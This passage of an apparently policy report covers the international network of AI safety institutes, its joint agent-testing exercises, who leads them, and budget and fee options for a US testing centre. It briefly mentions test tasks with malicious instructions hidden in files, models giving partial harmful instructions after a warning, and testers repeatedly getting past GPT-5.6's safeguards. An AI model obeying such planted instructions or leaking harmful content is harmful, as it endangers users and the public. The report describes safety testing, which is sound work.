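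In July 2025 the members turned to testing agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as finding a fake passport, which an agent should refuse, and harmless errands with a malicious instruction hidden in a file. Depending on the language, one model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks and the other between 14 and 35 per cent. An agent could also fail by refusing or mishandling a harmless task, so these figures partly measure competence rather than safety.

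Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two sets of hacking tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the amount of text an agent could process brought almost no extra successes. This is useful to institutes that pay by the amount of text, though it may not hold for more capable models.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three tests. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than the other members', and the pilot report names only its three leaders. The numbers of people are estimates based on the order of names.

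| Member | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models | People credited in the third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 |

There is no public breakdown of who paid for the tests. The leading institutes ran the main tests, so they probably paid for most of the computing, while each member covered its own staff. If each of the 70 people credited in the third test spent a month on it, staff time came to about £1.2 million at the British cost per head used in the staffing estimates. Britain supplied fewer of these people than Australia, despite having by far the largest budget. The smaller members therefore seem to contribute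 more people than the theory of alliances predicts, although the credits don't show how long anyone worked.

The only large sum announced at the Network's launch in 2024 was for research on AI-generated images, audio and text, not for the Network itself. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for this research, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. South Korea promised the most, $1.8 million a year for four years, and the total appears to count only one of those years. Another $3.8 million was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025, so part of that money may never have arrived.

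By October 2026 the Network had not published a fourth test. It had moved on to written guidance, with a list of agreed principles in February and the *Best Practice* guide in July. The guide covers automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out attacks on safeguards and mostly leaves out agents, though both subjects are more urgent. The narrow scope suits a new testing body with little money, and the members plan to give agents particular attention next.

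### Who sets the agenda

Britain shapes the work of other institutes mainly by giving away tools it has paid for. Its testing software, Inspect, comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, and other government bodies use it, according to the AI Security Institute. The private tester Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo Research's *Apollo Is Adopting Inspect* (2024) explains that pooling effort avoids duplicate work and that a common format makes tests easier to exchange. More than 50 contributors, including other safety institutes and AI companies, had added to Inspect within months of its release, so it is no longer a purely British product.

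British influence also extends to the content of the tests. In the third joint test, 28 of the 79 fraud tasks came from a set called AgentHarm, more than from any other source. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, co-wrote AgentHarm.

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence, and houses its secretariat in AISI, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 independent experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. Britain therefore has limited control over the conclusions, but its money keeps the project going, which matters most to governments without their own testers.

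AISI's findings also have influence abroad. The New York Times reported that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and that security experts widely cited its results. It also reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models, similar to the British approach. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain has often helped other countries set up similar bodies.

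Singapore is the best evidence that funding alone doesn't explain influence. Its institute has led part of every joint test with at most a tenth of AISI's budget. NIST is another counterexample, because the *Best Practice* guide builds mainly on a NIST document, even though Britain, as coordinator, led the work on such guidance. Britain's funding has given it wide reach through software, staff and a secretariat, but a small institute can still set the rules for a joint project if it is willing to do the work each time.

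### How smaller bodies work with less

Singapore saved time by turning an existing university centre into its institute. The institute's most influential output is probably the guide to marking answers in the joint tests, because annotators in the other institutes worked from it.

The electronics research institute that hosts South Korea's safety institute already employed engineers. In the third test, the South Korean team varied the models and their settings to see whether the results changed, and checked Singapore's marking of the English answers. The members drew on this work in the advice they published for other testers.

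Executive director Akiko Murakami told a 2024 symposium that the Japanese institute's staff includes officials on loan from ministries and many people, including some leaders, who work part-time and keep their jobs in industry, according to Digital Watch. The part-time staff bring recent knowledge, but they may have to judge their own employers' products. Japan co-led the language test and helped translate its questions, which the other members then used. Another Japanese research institute supplied 48 of the original questions.

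In May 2024 France's national testing laboratory and its computer science institute, Inria, announced a joint programme for testing AI models. The French body, INESIA, now coordinates such existing organisations without replacing them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a paper that INESIA wrote for the Network on testing with limited resources. INESIA advises testers to ask which decision a test will inform, start with a version that needs few resources and test in more depth only if that version finds something. It is not yet clear who has followed this advice, but the 13 fraud tasks that France contributed to the third test were immediately useful.

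India's institute is also a network of existing organisations, with a central hub and research spread across universities and other partners. India does not belong to the international Network, and its clearest influence so far came from its government hosting the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the Network's members planned to agree their next priorities. The members have tested models in Hindi and Telugu, which together have more than 400 million native speakers, without an Indian institute taking part.

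Australia took part in joint tests before it had announced an institute. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the outside researchers the department used, from the national science agency's Data61 to small firms such as Harmony Intelligence. These researchers ran some of the hacking tests behind the Network's advice on how much text to allow an agent. A government can evidently contribute serious work through contracts, though it may find it harder to keep the experience gained.

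Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third test, about an eighth of that test's fraud tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on two models, and the other members worked with them in their own languages. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing resources of its own.

### Specialisation and dependence

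The joint tests are a good argument for specialising in language and local knowledge. In Kiswahili and several other languages, models gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues observed that in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would sound impolite. A marker who doesn't speak the language well could misjudge either kind of answer.

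Using an AI model as the marker does not solve the problem. In the third test, automated markers disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. AISI could hire a few translators, but it would struggle to match a Kenyan team's knowledge of the scams that Kenyans face.

A small institute becomes dependent when it supplies this knowledge and others control the rest. Kenya designed tasks but had no documented role in running them, and Singapore's institute supplied the framework for scoring them. Adan and colleagues argue that more resources on the same terms would not close this gap, because Kenya still could not decide alone what counts as a risk or repeat the test later. They also point out that Canada, a rich country, ran no models either. National income therefore does not explain the pattern. The reports don't show whether either country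 wanted a larger role.

Computing is probably not the main obstacle. Adan and colleagues describe a speech recognition study for which Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, needed only about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors, which would cost $60 at a hypothetical $3 an hour. Testing a large chatbot costs more, but a small institute could afford to run modest language tests itself. As a remedy, Adan and colleagues propose giving each participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the test to lead. This would require little from the larger members.

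The joint tests did nothing to solve the harder problem of access to unreleased models. The first two used open-weight models, and the third added closed ones. When Mythos appeared, most governments had to rely on what AISI and Anthropic chose to publish. An institute that specialises in Kiswahili may find a serious fault in a model, but usually only after people in Kenya have started using it.

Specialising by type of risk is more dangerous than specialising by language. If one country did all the biological testing and then cut its institute's budget, the others would have no staff ready to take over. Two institutes with overlapping skills cost more, but they can check each other's results. In the pilot, for example, three teams got different scores from the same maths problems.

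### When the United States goes quiet

The United States once chaired the Network and now takes a smaller part in it. It missed the third joint test but has not left. In 2026 NIST published its own notice of the agreed principles, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The AI Security Institute reports that it and the US centre also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

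In the numerical example, the small countries would lose everything if the large one stopped paying. None of them would fund the first million alone, although it is worth 3 million to the five together. The real Network had a second large contributor, and Britain took over the coordination. Past American work remained useful. Although no Americans took part in the third test, Seah and colleagues note that it ran one set of hacking tasks on code from the US centre.

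Old code and guidance go out of date, however, and other countries cannot replace the centre's new findings as easily. When the centre stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, these countries lost free information about closed American models, which most of the countries could not test before release.

AISI's own access was interrupted in September, so it cannot reliably fill the gap. Governments that rely on AISI's findings would have lost their best alternative source at the same time. Kendall wants Britain to work more closely with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. They could pool staff and computing and spread the cost of new tests, but they could not compel access to American models. The EU AI Office can compel access, but confidentiality rules limit what it may pass on to the other members.

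## How much is enough and who should pay

Jay Obernolte's figure of about $100 million a year for the US centre is a rough estimate. Transformer reports that the $20 million in his bill matches a ceiling House appropriators had set for such bills. Neither figure was calculated from the work the centre would do.

An adequate budget for an institute can be estimated by adding up the cost of its tasks, copying another institute's budget, or comparing AI with other technologies that governments oversee for safety.

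### Adding up the work

IFP estimates that a fully equipped US centre would cost $84 million. Of this, $52 million would pay for specialists to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI plan, and $32 million would cover management, support staff, overheads, computing and contracts. A centre with more tasks would cost more, such as the "CAISI+" proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which would also coordinate the response to AI crises.

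Counting tests is another way to check Obernolte's figure. The middle case in the table assumes that the five companies that have had testing agreements with the centre each release three major models a year, and that the centre also tests ten Chinese or other open-weight models. It also assumes that the centre tests each model in four areas, as AISI did with GPT-5.6.

The other assumptions are the same in all three cases:

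- A test in one area takes 20 weeks of one person's work and $240,000 of model use at full price.
- An employee costs $350,000 a year and works 44 weeks.
- Ten people per area build new tests and replace old ones.
- There is one manager or support worker for every eight specialists.
- Overheads add 10 per cent to staff costs, and contracts and grants add another 10 per cent to that subtotal.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
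|---|---|---|---|
| Models per year | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Areas tested per model | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tests per year | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| Staff running tests | 9 | 45 | 91 |
| Staff building tests | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Staff on standards, advice and foreign partners | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Management and support | 4 | 13 | 21 |
| Staff, overheads and contracts | $16m | $50m | $81m |
| Model use | $5m | $24m | $48m |
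| Total | $21m | $74m | $129m |

Obernolte's $100 million falls between the middle and wide cases. It is a reasonable figure for a centre that tests nearly every leading model in depth, but too high for one that concentrates on a few grave risks. These estimates are sensitive to their assumptions. The middle case would cost $96 million if each test took 40 weeks of work instead of 20, and $50 million if companies waived their charges for model use. The middle case is close to IFP's $84 million, but this is weak confirmation because the middle case uses IFP's cost per employee and its percentages for overheads and contracts.

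The centre could not spend $100 million well in its first year, so a budget that rose in steps would waste less. Growing from about 30 people to the 118 in the middle case would take just over a year at the rate AISI grew, and probably longer under American citizenship and clearance rules.

The president's request for fiscal 2027 already included $27 million for the centre, according to IFP. That is slightly more than the narrow case and close to IFP's minimum of $26 million. The White House drew up the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The House committee has since proposed no more than $15 million.

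### Copying AISI or a safety regulator

How much the United States would have to spend to match AISI depends heavily on the measure used. Matching its planned £60 million would cost $80 million. Matching its share of GDP would cost about $600 million, and IFP calculates that matching its share of government spending would cost $850 million. The two larger figures reflect Britain's priorities more than the amount of testing to be done. AISI's budget also came out of a spending negotiation, so copying it assumes that the British Treasury chose the right amount.

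Established regulators cost far more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, has a budget of $971.5 million for fiscal 2026, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It allocates $682 million of this to 95 operating reactors, or $7.2 million each. At that price, overseeing 25 AI models would cost $180 million a year. The US centre costs about three cents per American. The Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, had a 2025 budget of $10.43 per American, according to an agency summary.

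These regulators inspect sites, issue licences and defend their decisions in court, but the US centre does none of this. If Congress gave the centre the power to license models, the comparison would be fairer and $100 million might be too little. Aviation is a poor guide because the Federal Aviation Administration spends most of its money running air traffic control.

### Fees and levies

Companies pay for much of the American oversight of nuclear power and medicines. The FDA figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

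| Fiscal 2026 | Budget | From fees | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | $971.5m | $818.8m | 84% |
| FDA, whole agency | $7,069m | $3,641m | 52% |
| FDA, human drugs | $2,498m | $1,813m | 73% |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges companies $337 for each hour its staff spend on licences and inspections, which brings in $188 million. It also charges licence holders annual fees, which work much like a levy on the industry and bring in $631 million. The fee for an operating reactor is about $5.6 million a year. Taxpayers cover work such as general homeland security, which no single company should have to pay for.

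The NRC's hourly rate rose from $318 in 2025 mainly because the agency expected to have 121 fewer people working directly on its tasks, so each remaining hour had to cover more overhead. An AI institute with high turnover would face the same problem. In August 2026 the NRC also began capping fees for some reviews, under an order from President Trump. Companies can now predict their costs, but the regulator loses money when a review runs over the cap, so it has a reason to finish early.

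The FDA's experience suggests that fees can speed up a regulator's work. Congress introduced them in 1992, and the median time to approve a drug fell from 29 months in 1987 to 17 months within two years of the change, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors. The fees plausibly caused the drop, since they paid for more reviewers, but comparing two dates cannot rule out other causes. The share of reviewed drugs that the FDA approved also rose, from 60 per cent in the early 1990s to 80 per cent by 2000, which could reflect better applications or lower standards.

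The evidence on independence is mixed. *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?* records a complaint by David Graham, an FDA drug safety officer for almost 20 years, that the agency's mission was to "approve drugs and make industry happy". But *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review, cites research showing that large companies got faster decisions than small ones before the fees, and that this advantage shrank afterwards. If the fees had bought favours for the biggest payers, the advantage should have grown. The fees might still have made the agency friendlier to the whole industry.

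Industry clearly has a say in how the FDA uses the fees it collects from drug companies. The law on these fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency and the companies negotiate in private, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*. Patients' and consumers' groups meet separately with the FDA.

Fees may also weaken the case for public money. The law requires them to add to tax funding, not replace it. Between 2021 and 2026, tax funding for the FDA's human drugs budget fell from $689 million to $685 million, while fee funding grew from $1,308 million to $1,813 million. *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*, a Pink Sheet article, cites agency sources who said the FDA might have to cut programmes without fees to reach the required spending on programmes with them.

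AI companies could easily afford similar charges. The middle case comes to about $3 million per model. *Regulatory efforts to address the access gap for foreign new drugs* puts the FDA's 2024 fee at just over $4 million per drug application. If five companies split the whole $74 million equally, each would pay about $15 million, or roughly 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's reported operating expenses.

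A drug company pays regulatory fees because it cannot sell a medicine without approval, but an AI company can refuse a voluntary test, and a fee would give it another reason to refuse. Fees for each test therefore make sense only where the law requires the test. A levy would also need a law, but a company would owe the same amount whether or not it shared a model early. Congress could base the levy on turnover, which would spare small developers.

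An industry levy would not free the US centre from Congress. The NRC sets its fees to match the budget Congress has passed, and the FDA can collect and spend only what the yearly appropriation allows. A levy would make a larger budget easier to defend, but Congress could still pass that budget months late.

General taxation remains the simplest way to pay for the core staff, because it creates no obligation to the companies and even the wide case costs less than 40 cents per American. IFP also suggests moving money within NIST, whose managers have considerable freedom in how they spend about 70 per cent of its research account. However, the $10 million ceiling for the centre means they can move little money to it in 2026.

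### Company credits and company lobbying

OpenAI promised the British AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits plus technical help, according to a government text that The St Kitts Nevis Observer published as *Great Britain*. Both companies will also give the lab special access to their models.

This helps the lab a great deal. Searching for vaccines and early signs of an outbreak may take far more model use than a public budget would cover, and companies often restrict the biological abilities of the models they sell to ordinary customers.

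The conflict of interest arises if the lab has to report that a supplier's model could help someone make a weapon. Its researchers will also build their software around the models they get for free, which will make it hard to switch suppliers. The people on both sides know each other well. Matt Clifford, who praised the lab on behalf of Anthropic, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). That does not show anything improper happened, but it is a good reason for clear rules. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest, according to The New York Times.

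The government plans to run the lab as an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, and hopes to attract philanthropic money. Philanthropy would help most because it would make the lab less dependent on two suppliers. The committee may be a weaker safeguard because some of its members will come from industry. A contract could do more by guaranteeing the credits for several years, whatever the lab publishes, and by giving the suppliers no say over its findings. The government could also leave assessments of the suppliers' models to AISI, although OpenAI has pledged money to a research fund that AISI leads.

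Donors can also give through a foundation instead of funding the scientists directly. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a charitable foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST. IFP would use the foundation for fellowships and partnerships and keep funding the centre's core work with public money. This division is sensible, provided donors cannot choose which models the centre tests.

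Companies also lobby for public funding of these institutes. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* called for a permanent US centre with "sufficient funding", without naming a sum. Once the centre had enough experts, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. But the centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline for lack of staff or computing power, the company could release the model without penalty.

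OpenAI has a commercial interest in that combination. CNA's *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* reports that Sam Altman went to Washington that week to ask for more testing money and argue against compulsory approvals, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes the implicit bargain as government testing without a government licence. More funding could still be good policy, even if it benefits OpenAI.

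The deadline rule would make the size of the budget much more important. With a four-week deadline, the 45 testers in the middle case could complete nine tests, enough to cover two models in all four areas. If four companies submitted models in the same month, two of them could go on sale without a government test. Congress could prevent this by extending the deadline when several models arrive together, or by paying for spare capacity.

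### Objections to spending more

Some sceptics doubt that more testing makes AI safer. AISI kept finding ways through GPT-5.6's safeguards, so another hundred testers might only find more faults. The New York Times adds that AISI's researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, which limits what they can discover. But government tests in 2025 helped OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, and OpenAI made some of its fixes within one business day.

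The sceptics are right that the number of tests is a poor target. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* warns that broad biological testing could draw attention to lesser risks, and notes that the leading companies already do much of it. It says the US centre should first decide which outcomes would be worst, then build tests for the abilities that could lead to them. This supports something like the narrow case, with money for more areas only after the first tests prove useful.

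Other critics would leave most testing to private auditors. OpenAI endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and Illinois already requires independent verification of some company disclosures. Private firms can pay market salaries and grow quickly, but an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. A similar conflict of interest arose in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019.

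Private audits would therefore reduce public spending but not eliminate it. The government would still have to license the auditors, repeat some of their work, and run the tests that need secret information. At about $400,000 per test, repeating ten of the hundred tests in the middle case would cost $4 million a year. Britain also wants a market for such auditors, but its plan has no dedicated funding, as techUK points out.

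A third group would put law and enforcement first. After the attack on Hugging Face, Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) asked Congress to investigate and consider stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could only do its current work "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

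This objection is strongest in the United States, where officials were free to ignore the centre's findings in June. But a regulator needs evidence that will stand up in court, and hiring people who can produce it takes more than a year. Congress can therefore start paying for testers while it debates their powers. If it later makes testing compulsory, it can charge the companies for it.
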